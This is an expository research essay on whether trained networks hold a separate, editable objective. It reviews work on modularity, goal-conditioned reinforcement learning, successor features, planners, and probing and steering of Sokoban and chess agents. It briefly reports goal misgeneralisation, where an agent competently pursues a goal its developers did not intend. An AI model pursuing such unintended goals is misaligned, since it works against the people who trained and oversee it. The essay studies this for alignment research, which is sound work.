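The map agent has a definite objective, although an observer has to read its program to identify it. Other systems may have no definite objective. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* claims that no agent, human or otherwise, has values unless we make strong assumptions about its rationality.

Its example is an agent with two buttons. The agent's complete algorithm is to keep pressing button 0 until an outside observer presses a switch, then keep pressing button 1 until the observer presses the switch again, and so on. We could say that the agent wants to press whichever button the switch selects, or that it wants to press button 0 and the switch sometimes overrides it. Because we know the whole algorithm, the choice between these descriptions can't depend on some hidden fact about the agent's program.

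The example is convincing for an agent this simple, but it doesn't show the same of every agent. The map agent has a part that ranks outcomes, which the button agent lacks. A trained network could be like either, or have a clear objective in some situations and only habits in others.

### Evidence beyond past behaviour

The easiest test is to give the system a new goal. *Behavior versus structure* points out that a system's structure determines what it does with inputs nobody has tried. A table that matches the map agent on every familiar journey will therefore fail on an unfamiliar one. The test requires some way to give the system a goal, and the goal must be really new to it. Failure is hard to interpret, because the system may have a general planner but not know the way. Success is evidence against a table but does not solve the tea and coffee problem, because responses to new goals are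 only more behaviour.

Examining a system's internals can reveal more than observing its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls a bet by Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She may want to win money, or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him. Two different algorithms would both lead her to call in this hand. If her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's confidence and calls when it is below one half, she wants Bob to win.

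This works only if the variable that seems to represent the chance of winning really does. A neural network's variables are unlabelled, and a researcher who trains a probe to find the goal must first decide what would count as a goal. An activation that matches the destination might represent the network's target, or it might only record where such journeys usually end.

Changing the network's internal values can distinguish these cases. If changing a stored number from 73 to 12 sends the agent to cell 12 from anywhere in the building, the number works as its goal. The experimenter has to know which part to change, and the change must not put the network into a state so unusual that its response shows nothing about how it normally works. Researchers have run such experiments on game-playing agents.

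Even a perfect intervention would not rule out the anti-rational description, in which the agent hates cell 12 and always does what it hates most. People reject such descriptions because they share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which they did not learn from observation alone. One example, from *Normative assumptions*, is that people's stated regrets are accurate. An engineer who only wants to redirect the agent doesn't need such an assumption, because changing the number has the same effect under either description. Someone who wants an AI to learn what people value does need one, because the AI should serve tea to a tea drinker who likes it, but something else to one who hates tea and always does what they hate most.

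## Whether varied tasks make networks modular

A separate objective would be less surprising if training tended to divide networks into working parts of any kind. A *module* is a group of units with many connections to one another and few to the rest of the network. Simulated evolution usually doesn't produce modules, though people often expect optimisation to do so because animals and well-designed machines have them. In these simulations, candidate designs mutate at random and the better ones leave more copies. According to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, non-modular solutions are far more numerous and usually better. Even a population that starts with a modular solution soon loses it, because there are so many possible connections between modules that one of them nearly always helps.

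The forum post *Evolution of Modularity* asks why biological evolution produces modules when these simulations don't. Researchers have found at least two conditions that make simulated evolution more likely to produce them.

### Changing goals and costly connections

Kashtan and Alon (2005) found that evolved networks and logic circuits became modular when their goals kept changing but the subgoals stayed the same, a condition called *modularly varying goals*. With a fixed goal, evolution produced non-modular networks. In one task, a network sees four pixels on the left and four on the right, and the goal alternates between reporting whether there is an object on both sides and reporting whether there is one on either side. A network with a separate detector for each side recovers quickly after each switch because it only has to change the step that combines the detectors' answers. *Neural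 Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* reports that varying goals produce modularity only at certain rates of change and can fail to do so in other types of network.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, produced modular networks with a fixed goal by favoring short connections. They evolved networks for 25,000 generations on the "both sides" task, selecting for performance alone in half of the trials and for both performance and short connections in the other half. They measured modularity with Q, the share of connections that lie inside modules minus the share expected in a random network with the same number of connections. For example, if a network has 22 connections and splits into equal halves with 10 connections inside each, the first share is 20/22 and the second is about one half, so Q is about 0.41.

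| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

The last two rows come from further trials with networks that had already reached perfect performance on the first task. Changing goals at the best rate produced about as much modularity as the connection cost, and combining them produced more.

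When Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity, they found networks that performed perfectly at every level of modularity. Selecting for performance alone therefore does not favor modular networks. The connection cost also increased modularity, though less, on a task that can't be divided because it needs information from all eight pixels. Some of the measured modularity must therefore come from sparse wiring rather than from the structure of the task. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) similarly found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* that modules made of smaller modules did not evolve without a connection cost, even when the task had that structure.

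### What gradient descent lacks

Ordinary training of a dense network, one whose weights are nearly all nonzero, meets neither condition. When developers train a network on many tasks, they usually mix them, so each step optimizes roughly the same average loss over tasks. The input identifies the task, so the network can switch tasks without changing any weights and gains little from being easy to rewire.

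Varied tasks could still favour modules by creating a risk of interference. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* describes organisms whose genes have to produce a new pattern of activity in some conditions while preserving an old one in others. Modules help by keeping the two patterns separate. A network that handles many tasks with one set of weights faces a similar risk. But *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that gradient descent on large networks tends not to find modular solutions even when the tasks are modular.

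Dense networks normally save no computation by having fewer connections, because a weight of zero takes as much computation as any other weight. Many developers add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights (an L2 penalty), but this can encourage a network to spread its work over more connections. Suppose two inputs carry the same signal and a unit needs a total weight of 2 on it. Two weights of 1 give a penalty of 1² + 1² = 2, while a single weight of 2 gives a penalty of 4. Under an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, both arrangements give a penalty of 2. An L1 penalty also pushes a small weight towards zero as hard as a large one, so unneeded connections disappear.

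In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) compared these penalties by training small networks to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from the same two numbers. They silenced each weight in turn to see which calculations it affected, then tested the network with only the weights most important to one calculation. Without a penalty, keeping about a quarter of the weights did not fully preserve that calculation. With a strong L1 penalty, far fewer weights performed it almost as well as the whole network, while the other calculations became less accurate. A score for how specialised the important weights were to single calculations rose from 0.277 to 0.883 in the deepest of the three scored layers. The first layer remained largely shared between calculations. An L2 penalty produced larger and less specialised parts.

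Shi and colleagues also rebuilt a composite calculation by reconnecting the extracted parts without retraining, which is good evidence that the parts were real components. However, each calculation had its own output units, which probably made it easier for the deeper layers to specialise.

The penalty in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* comes from a different idea, that signals in the brain are noisy. Networks did not become modular without noise, or when noise was only added to the signal. They did become modular with a penalty that multiplies each unit's activity by the squared size of its outgoing weights. In effect, this is another penalty on connections, and it is larger for more active units.

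### Looking for modules in trained networks

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for modules in the weights alone. They divided each network's neurons into 12 groups X₁ to X₁₂ and calculated

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ),

where vol(Xᵢ) is the total strength of the connections of the neurons in a group and W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) is the part of it that leads outside the group. A low n-cut means that the network divides easily. Small image classifiers had an n-cut between 10.2 and 10.4 before training, so about 86 per cent of each group's connection strength led outside. Training usually lowered this.

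A few large weights can make any network easier to divide, so Filan and colleagues also compared each trained network with copies whose weights they shuffled within each layer. Large classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs reliably divided better than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies. Smaller networks often divided better than all 50 of their shuffled copies if they were trained with pruning, which removes weak connections, or dropout, which switches off random units. But medium-sized networks trained on a smaller set of photographs typically did no better than their shuffled copies unless they were trained with both dropout and pruning.

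One experiment tested whether divisible tasks lead to divisible networks. Each image showed two handwritten digits side by side. Some networks were trained to name the digit in images where both were the same, and others to add two different digits, which favors processing the halves separately. The adding networks were more divisible relative to their shuffled copies, but their n-cut was no lower. Directly penalizing poor divisibility during training made a small network more modular and reduced its accuracy only slightly.

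None of this shows that the groups do different jobs. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (*Are Neural Nets Modular?*, 2020) therefore defined modules by function. They trained a network, froze its weights, and learned a *mask*, a list of which weights to keep, so that the remaining weights could still do one chosen subtask. They asked whether networks specialise, using different weights for different functions, and whether networks reuse the same weights when a task requires the same function twice.

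Csordás and colleagues found some specialisation. When a network had to add or multiply two numbers, depending on an extra input, the two operations shared fewer weights in the middle layers than at the input and output. In another test, however, networks had to compute both a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The networks could have reused one adder for both sums, but they learned two. When the researchers removed the weights that a recurrent network needed for the first sum, its accuracy fell to 2 per cent on that sum and stayed at about 100 per cent on the other. A recurrent network runs the same weights at every time step, so it could have computed the sums one after the other with a single adder.

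This is evidence against the idea that networks will naturally learn one routine and reuse it for many subproblems. John Wentworth used that idea to argue that search machinery would accept new goals. Csordás and colleagues suspect that routing is the difficulty. To reuse an adder, a network has to bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same form and send the results to different places. Ordinary networks have no separate mechanism for this, so the weights that move information also tend to change it.

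Their tests on language commands and mathematics problems had similar results. In the language tests, a network had to translate commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". After training the network on all kinds of command, they learned a mask on a subset that was enough to work out every rule. The weights that the mask kept did much worse on the remaining commands, so the network must have had some weights specific to particular combinations. This happened in both a transformer and a recurrent network.

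The result can change when a network runs short of weights. In a series of tasks that differed only in how the pixels of handwritten digits were rearranged, networks shared few weights between tasks until they ran out of free ones. This fits the argument from compactness, but only for networks short of weights. Large language models have many weights but also a lot to learn, so they may be under more pressure to reuse weights than these small networks were.

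Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, used masks to look for the steps inside a single task. Their networks had to find the odd one out among four images or sentences. In one task, three images showed a shape that was inside another shape and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. If a network checks the two conditions separately, it should contain weights that can detect "inside" but not "touching", and removing those weights should harm performance on "inside" more than on "touching".

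Many of the networks showed this pattern, though most did not divide the task perfectly. An image network that had to judge number and contact seemed to handle contact in a small subnetwork and number more diffusely. Some results were no different from those for networks with random weights, so a search for masks can find apparent modules even when training did not create them. Pretraining on general text made a language model's subnetworks more consistent, but similar pretraining did not help the image networks. The language result is some evidence that broad training promotes modules, but the model had only four layers. Lepori and colleagues also had to specify in advance which steps to look for.

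### What clean circuits cost

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) imposed a much stricter limit on connections in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then looked for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected units, that could do each of 20 simple tasks.

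One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit that does this, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, then copies the type to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Across the tasks, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss. Removing everything outside the circuit preserved performance on the task, while removing the circuit severely damaged it.

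A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable capability, both in training and in use. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits clearer but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both. Still, Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits clear beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect better methods to remove some of the inefficiency, but think sparse networks are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones. Some units in their sparse models still did several jobs, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

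A developer who wants the most capable model for a given budget will therefore train a dense one, and won't get circuits this clean. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) similarly found that many individual nonzero weights in a sparse transformer had their own explanation, far more than in dense models.

Dense models may still carry out the same computations in a less localised form, perhaps because of superposition, in which features share units. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with translators between their activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second test on a different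 task. They also found that one sparse model estimated how deeply lists were nested by averaging over the text, so a very long list could make it get the depth wrong. Very long lists caused the same error in similarly capable dense models.

### Modules for skills and a module for goals

In these experiments, most of the pressure towards modules comes from added constraints, such as penalties on connections. Capability adds some pressure when network capacity is limited or when subgoals keep recurring in new combinations, but no experiment here shows that capability alone can divide a large network cleanly.

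The modules also don't count as objectives, because they detect objects, add numbers or close strings, and none of them ranks outcomes. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) comes closer, because it trained agents to navigate. With a connection cost, their networks split into one module for horizontal movement and another for vertical movement. (Beyond a certain strength, the cost made the agents' reward collapse.) An agent in the ten-by-ten building could be divided similarly, with one module that compares its row with the destination's row and another that compares the columns. If its goal were to reach cell 73, the 7 would then be in one module and the 3 in the other, so a network can be very modular without having a module for its goal.

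Kashtan and Alon's experiments with changing goals give a better reason to expect a separation between world model and objective. When the task switches from "both sides" to "either side", the detectors stay useful and only the final step has to change. The detectors are a little like knowledge and the final step is a little like an objective, so training a system on changing goals in an unchanging world might separate the two. But this reasoning applies only to goals that vary. If the objective stays the same throughout training, these experiments give no reason to expect the network to store it separately, and every module could be built around it.

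## Agents trained to take a goal as an input

Reinforcement learning researchers often train agents on changing goals in an unchanging world. They usually supply the goal as an input, so the network can switch goals without any change to its weights. This is called *goal-conditioned* reinforcement learning, and the second agent in the building, the network with a destination input, is an example. Its designers gave it a goal input and chose the form of the goals and the reward for each one, so its goal is separately editable by design. What the network learns determines how much of the rest of it serves every goal and how well it handles goals it never trained on.

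### One value function for every goal

An ordinary *value function* V(s) estimates the future reward from state s for a single goal. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) made the goal a second input, V(s, g). In the simplest version, each goal is a state, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for entering it, discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay.

With γ = 0.9 and no inner walls, cell 41 is five moves from the goal at cell 73 and has a value of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The cells to its east and south have a value of 0.73, and those to its north and west 0.59, so the agent should go east or south. If the goal changes to cell 12, the same function gives higher values to the cells north and east of cell 41.

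Schaul and colleagues computed V with two networks. One turns the state into a short list of numbers, the other does the same for the goal, and V is the sum of the products of matching entries. In a small grid with deadly lava, lists of seven numbers were enough to reach a policy quality of about 90, on a scale from 0 for random moves to 100 for optimal ones.

The two networks don't cleanly separate knowledge from goals, because the goal network also has to encode a lot about the world. To give the right values, a goal's list must reflect which states are close to that goal. When Schaul and colleagues plotted the lists, the goal lists showed the grid's loop and dead ends as clearly as the state lists did. If someone blocked a corridor, both networks would need new weights.

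After training on a random half of the possible goals, the networks also gave useful values for the other half. In a harder test, Schaul and colleagues trained a network only on goals in three of four rooms and then gave it goals in the fourth. The network had learned about the fourth room as a place to start from, and its two halves shared features so that knowledge about states could carry over to goals, but its policy quality on the new goals was 24 per cent.

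### Relabelling failed attempts

An untrained agent rarely reaches a distant goal by chance, so at first it gets almost no useful reward. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) compares the agent to a hockey player who misses the net on the right. The player can still learn from the miss, because the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

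Their method stores each attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with a goal the agent reached. If an agent heading for cell 73 ends up in cell 58, the same journey counts as a failure to reach 73 and a success in reaching 58. This is valid because the goal affects which moves the agent chooses but not where those moves lead.

In one test, an agent had to flip n switches, one at a time, to match a random target pattern, and it received a reward of −1 for every step until it succeeded. Forty switches have about a trillion patterns, so an agent is very unlikely to find the target by chance. A standard method solved the task with up to 13 switches without relabelling and up to 50 with it. On three tasks with a simulated robot arm (pushing, sliding and lifting an object), the basic method failed without relabelling and succeeded almost every time with it.

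Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained the arm with the same goal in every attempt. Relabelling still helped, but the arm learned faster when the goals varied, so they recommend training on several goals even if only one matters. This is some evidence against Beren Millidge's view that flexibility takes more resources, since varying the goals sped up training here. However, they compared only learning speed, and a network specialised for one goal might still be smaller or run faster after training.

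Relabelling only works for certain goals. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists the assumptions that relabelling usually requires: the developers can calculate the reward for any goal, each goal is either achieved or not, and a known function gives the goal that each state achieves. That function is easy to write for "be in cell 58", but nobody can write it for a goal such as "do what the people in the building would want".

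### Successor features

A third method separates the goal from the agent's predictions with a formula. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each step by a list of features φ, such as how much food and water the agent picks up. A list of weights w gives the worth of each feature, so the reward for a step is

r = φ·w,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The *successor features* ψ(s, a) are the total amounts of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a particular policy, with later amounts discounted. The expected total reward is then

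Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w.

The agent learns ψ from experience. When the goal changes, it only needs a new w to recalculate every Q-value.

Suppose an agent in a corridor can go east or west but cannot turn back, and the two features are bottles of water and sandwiches. The room to the west has one bottle and two sandwiches. The storeroom to the east has two lockers, one with three bottles and the other with five sandwiches, and the agent can open only one. It trained with w = (1, 0), so only water counted, and learned to go east and open the water locker. Without discounting, its values in the corridor are as follows.

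| Action | ψ (water, sandwiches) | Q if only water counts, w = (1, 0) | Q if only sandwiches count, w = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| West | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |

Changing w makes the agent go west instead of east, with no retraining. But west is the wrong choice, because the agent could have gone east and taken five sandwiches from the storeroom. Its ψ for going east includes no sandwiches because ψ is calculated for the old policy, under which the agent would open the water locker.

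The agent may even have learned about the sandwiches. If it tried both lockers during training, its ψ for opening the second one is (0, 5), and it would choose correctly if someone put it in the storeroom. It makes a mistake in the corridor because its prediction of what going east leads to still depends on its old goal. Barreto and colleagues say that successor features decouple the environment's dynamics from its rewards, but they also state that ψ summarises the dynamics under one policy. An agent that planned by searching a map of the rooms would not have this problem.

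Their remedy is to store ψ for several policies and take the action with the highest Q-value under any of them. If the agent had also learned a policy for sandwiches, that policy's ψ for going east would be (0, 5), and the agent would go east. Barreto and colleagues prove that, compared with the best policy for the new goal, the agent loses at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φₘₐₓ × d + ε),

where φₘₐₓ is the largest size of the feature list, d is the distance from the new w to the nearest w the agent trained on, and ε is the largest error in its Q-values. The guarantee is therefore weaker for goals that are less like the old ones.

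The method worked well in two experiments. In the first, an agent moved through four rooms while the values of the objects in them changed 250 times. Even when it learned its own features from the first 20 tasks, it collected more than twice as much reward as another method that reused old policies. In the second, a simulated arm trained on four target positions and also improved on eight others it had not trained on. However, its features were its distances from all 12 targets, so the designers had already specified what it should predict for the test goals.

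The formula also limits which goals w can express. An agent whose features count only water and sandwiches can't represent a goal about noise. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantees hold even for rewards that no choice of weights matches exactly.

### Goals unlike those in training

A test on unseen goals can be easier when those goals are close to the ones used in training. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent that trains on goals on the black squares of a chessboard and then has to reach the white ones. Every white square is next to black ones, so the agent can interpolate between policies it has already learned. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, likewise attribute the success of networks that take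 a task description as input to their ability to interpolate.

Agents do worse when new goals lie outside the range they trained on. In *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents trained on goals in one quarter of a workspace and then faced goals anywhere in it. Both methods did worse than when they had trained on the whole workspace. The method designed to treat rotated situations as equivalent declined less, but its designers had built in the knowledge that the other quarters work the same way.

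A goal can also be new because reaching it requires parts of different journeys. If some recorded journeys go from the entrance to the stairs and others go from the stairs to the roof, none goes all the way from the entrance to the roof. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) treats such goals as a separate test for agents that learn by imitation. In training, these agents receive only goals that were reached in the journey they are imitating, while a planner with a map could join the two parts.

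Large robot models can now do some tasks they didn't train on. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) trained two of them by reinforcement learning on 45 simulated manipulation tasks and tested them on five others. The models succeeded in 69.9 and 59.3 per cent of attempts, about 20 and 18 percentage points more than before this training. This is better evidence of reusable machinery than success on the white squares would be, because the tasks themselves were new, not just the position of the target. But all five tasks involved handling objects, and the models failed at them quite often.

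Such failures don't show that a model has trouble taking the goal as an input. In *Failing Forward* (2026), a robot model trained only on successful attempts completed familiar kinds of task, such as lifting and stacking, in 10.7 to 16 per cent of attempts when the objects were new or the table was cluttered. The goals were ordinary, so the problem was probably what the model had learned about the objects.

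### Planners with a replaceable goal

Other systems have an explicit world model, and their planner takes the goal as a separate input, as the map agent does. In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) built one for small grid games. A neural network recognises objects such as walls, lava and doors in the first image. Explicit rules predict what each action does, and a formula states the goal, for example that the agent eventually reaches a certain cell. The planner adjusts a sequence of actions until the predicted future satisfies the formula as fully as possible. Someone can replace the formula or the rules without retraining the network.

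Andreoni and colleagues tested this with a door that started opening and closing at every step. Given new rules for the door, the system solved 94.9 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 7.2 per cent for a purely neural world model. The comparison favours the system, because nobody could give the neural model the new rule. In the main tests, the layouts and rules changed but the goal formula stayed the same. More importantly, people wrote the rules, so the clean division between world model and objective came from design, not training.

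The goal used in training can leave a gap in the world model a network learns. In *Dueling World Models* (2026), an agent collected 200,000 steps of experience in a grid of four rooms, but each attempt ended as soon as it reached the goal, so the data contained no step that started from the goal cell. The trained model placed an agent standing on that cell 10.5 cells away from its true position, so no imagined plan ended at the goal. Planning failed every time, although the model's predictions were perfect on data like its training data. When the agent that collected the data could walk through the goal cell, planning always succeeded.

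An agent with a complete world model and the right goal may still fail to reach that goal. Many planners simulate short sequences of actions, choose the one that ends closest to the goal, and repeat. In *Aim Short to Reach Far*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove that such a planner can stall forever even when its predictions are exact and it always finds the best short sequence.

In their example, the agent moves along the curve (s, s²) towards the point (2, 4). It can only move forwards, s grows by at most 1/8 per step, and the planner looks five steps ahead. At s = −1 the agent is at (−1, 1), and its squared distance from the goal is 3² + 3² = 18. Five full steps would take it to about (−0.38, 0.14), where the squared distance is 20.5, because the curve dips before it rises to the goal. Any shorter advance would also increase the distance, so the planner keeps the agent where it is.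 The agent would reach the goal if it aimed at a series of nearby points on the curve instead.

Liu and colleagues found the same problem in learned world models on four simulated tasks, with goals 100 to 150 actions away. The planner succeeded in 9.2 per cent of attempts on average when it aimed directly at the goal, and in 59.8 per cent when it aimed at a nearby point on a similar recorded route, with the same world model and search settings. Two rounds of search towards a nearby point worked better than thirty towards the final goal. On a task of pushing an object into place, 100 of the 125 failures were stalls, and all 89 successes with the nearby targets included a detour.

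This is a problem for anyone who hopes to redirect a system by replacing its goal. The final goal specifies where to end up, but a planner that looks only a few steps ahead also needs information about which nearby states are on the way there. This information is about the world, and it has to be worked out again for each new goal. In these experiments it came from recorded routes. If someone put a concept of human values into such a planner, the system might have an excellent world model and the right goal but still fail to reach it. A planner that searches all the way to the goal avoids this problem but takes much more computing time.

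### Why an agent adopts the goal it receives

An agent's success with many goals, including some new ones, is good evidence that the machinery it uses to pursue them is reusable, but it doesn't explain why the agent treats the input as its goal. The theorems about goal-conditioned agents show that a sufficiently capable one must contain a recoverable world model.

In training, the reward depends on the goal input, so gradient descent produces a network that acts on that input. This tendency is in the weights, and entering a different destination does not change it. Two different kinds of agent could result. One tries to reach whatever cell the input names. The other tries to get reward and has learned to use the input as information about where the reward is. Both go to cell 73 when the input is 73. But if the second agent learns that the reward has moved to cell 12 while the input still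 reads 73, it goes to cell 12, whereas the first still goes to cell 73.

In Barreto and colleagues' four-room experiment with successor features, the agent estimated w from the rewards it got rather than being given w. Its w was therefore a prediction about the environment, even though it served as the goal in the formula. The agent acted on w because its designers had written the rule "take the action with the highest ψ·w". In a network that learns its whole policy, training has to produce something equivalent to this rule, and nobody knows in advance exactly what that will be.

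Like the agent that detours through the canteen, this agent could have a standing objective alongside its goal input. Training that rewards only speed gives it no reason to stop preferring the canteen route when several routes are equally short. Going to the canteen when its goal input was blank would be better evidence of a standing objective.

An agent in an unfamiliar situation may competently pursue a goal that its developers did not intend, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether developers could predict such goals from how they trained the agent. It notes that researchers know comparatively little about how successive stages of training shape the final behaviour. The paper compares agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

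We also can't infer from agents with a goal input that networks would form a separate goal without one. Schaul and colleagues set aside the "thorny issue of where goals come from". In the robot-arm experiment with a single goal, the designers still gave the network a goal input. Prompts play a similar role for language models. To find out whether training alone can produce a separate goal, researchers have to look inside agents whose designers gave them no separate place for one.

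## Plans and goals found inside trained game-playing agents

Researchers have looked for plans and goals inside networks that play Sokoban and chess, solve mazes, and survive in a game resembling Minecraft. Nobody built a planner or a memory slot for a goal into these networks, so anything like that inside them came from training.

### How to read and change activations

The usual first step is a linear probe. For each possible answer k, such as "up" or "left", the probe has a list of weights wₖ, and it gives that answer the score

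lₖ = wₖ·g,

where g is the list of the network's activations. The probe's reading is the answer with the highest score. Researchers compare it with a baseline probe trained on the raw input or on a network with random weights, because only the margin over the baseline is evidence that training put the information there.

To test whether the network uses the information a probe finds, researchers change activations while the network runs and see what happens to its output. In *ablation*, they set some activations to zero. In *activation patching*, they replace some with activations from a run on a different input. In *steering*, they add a fixed list of numbers to the activations, often a probe's weights.

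Suppose g is (1, 2), the weights for "up" are (2, 0) and those for "left" are (0, 2). The scores are 2 and 4, so the probe predicts "left". Adding the weights for "up" changes g to (3, 2) and the scores to 6 and 4, so the probe now predicts "up". The prediction is bound to change whatever the network does with g, so the experiment is informative only if the agent then goes up.

### Learned planning in Sokoban

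In Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid. It can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a type of agent called DRC. Its network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, using the same weights each time. Each layer stores 32 activations for every square of the board. The design has no component for predicting the effects of actions, but DRC agents solve more levels when they have to wait before their first move, as one would expect if they used the time to plan.

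For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe used only the activations at a single square and had 160 weights, so it was too small to compute a plan by itself. The probes did far better than a probe on the raw observation. Over the whole board, their predictions tended to form connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

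Bush and colleagues also watched these routes develop. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, which resembles bidirectional search. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the way to another box. It switched to a longer route before making the mistake. These examples were selected, but the experimenters also measured how well the decoded plans predicted what the agent went on to do, and the predictions improved when they made it wait for five steps.

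To test whether the plans guide the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. In the third layer, these edits made the agent walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of trials and push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent. The plan can therefore be recovered and edited separately. However, a trial counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level, so these edits changed its route but not its goal.

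Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, could read the plan without a probe. Their agent had the same design, with 96 channels that each hold one activation for every square. In 59 of these, which they call path channels, a high value on a square generally means that the agent will move, or push a box, in a certain direction from there. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while doing so to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

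The weights that extend the plans contain part of a world model. They form kernels, small grids of weights that the network applies identically at every square. One kind of kernel copies a high value in a "right" channel to the next square on the right, because pushing a box right moves it there. In the ten-by-ten building, the rule that a move east adds 1 to the cell number is similarly compact, because it covers every cell.

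Walls produce negative values in the path channels, which stop a plan from running through the walls. When a route hits a wall, the kernels also spread these negative values back along the route, weakening it until another can take over. When two routes for the same box compete, the channels for different directions suppress each other and the stronger one wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same structures in four more networks trained from different random starts. They also used this knowledge to improve the agent. It had trained on 10×10 boards (including the outer walls) and could solve one zigzag puzzle only up to size 15×15, because the plan faded over longer distances. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let the agent solve it up to 25×25.

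This is good evidence against the view that networks have too little computing time to search. The agent grows a few routes from both ends at once, which takes far less computation than listing complete plans and comparing them. Its design probably helps, though, because its kernels suit a world in which the same rules apply on every square, and repeating the layers lets it reuse a routine without learning it again. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a network without repeated layers and in a second game, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

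### Whether the Sokoban agent has a separate objective

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their agent is a mesa-optimizer, with both an internal planning process and a learned value function. The evidence is strong for the planning process but weaker for a distinct objective, because a high activation in a path channel both indicates which way to push and determines whether that route is chosen over the alternatives.

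The agent's preference for short routes shows how closely its plans and goals are connected. Training deducted 0.1 reward per step, but the path channels do not record route length. The agent usually chooses short routes because the plans for them reach the destination first. Taufeeque and colleagues started the agent with two partly built plans, one for a route of 13 squares and one for a route of 7, each with two squares left to fill in. The agent chose the longer route. When the longer plan had three squares left and the shorter plan had two, it chose the shorter. The preference is therefore a side effect of how the search runs, with no stored length penalty that someone could change.

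The search is partly retargetable. Moving a target on the board changes where the agent's plans lead, because the agent observes the targets. But there is no obvious way to give the search a goal such as "keep the boxes away from the walls". The kernels that start a plan respond to boxes and targets, because the task throughout training was to bring them together.

### Look-ahead in chess

The earlier evidence for learned look-ahead came from Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with a tree search that engineers wrote. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. The network has 109 million weights and separate activations for each of the 64 squares. It learned by imitating a planner,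 because its training examples came from the tree search, but nobody built a planner into it.

They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move counting both sides. If the network looks ahead, the activations on h4 should affect its decision to move the knight to g6.

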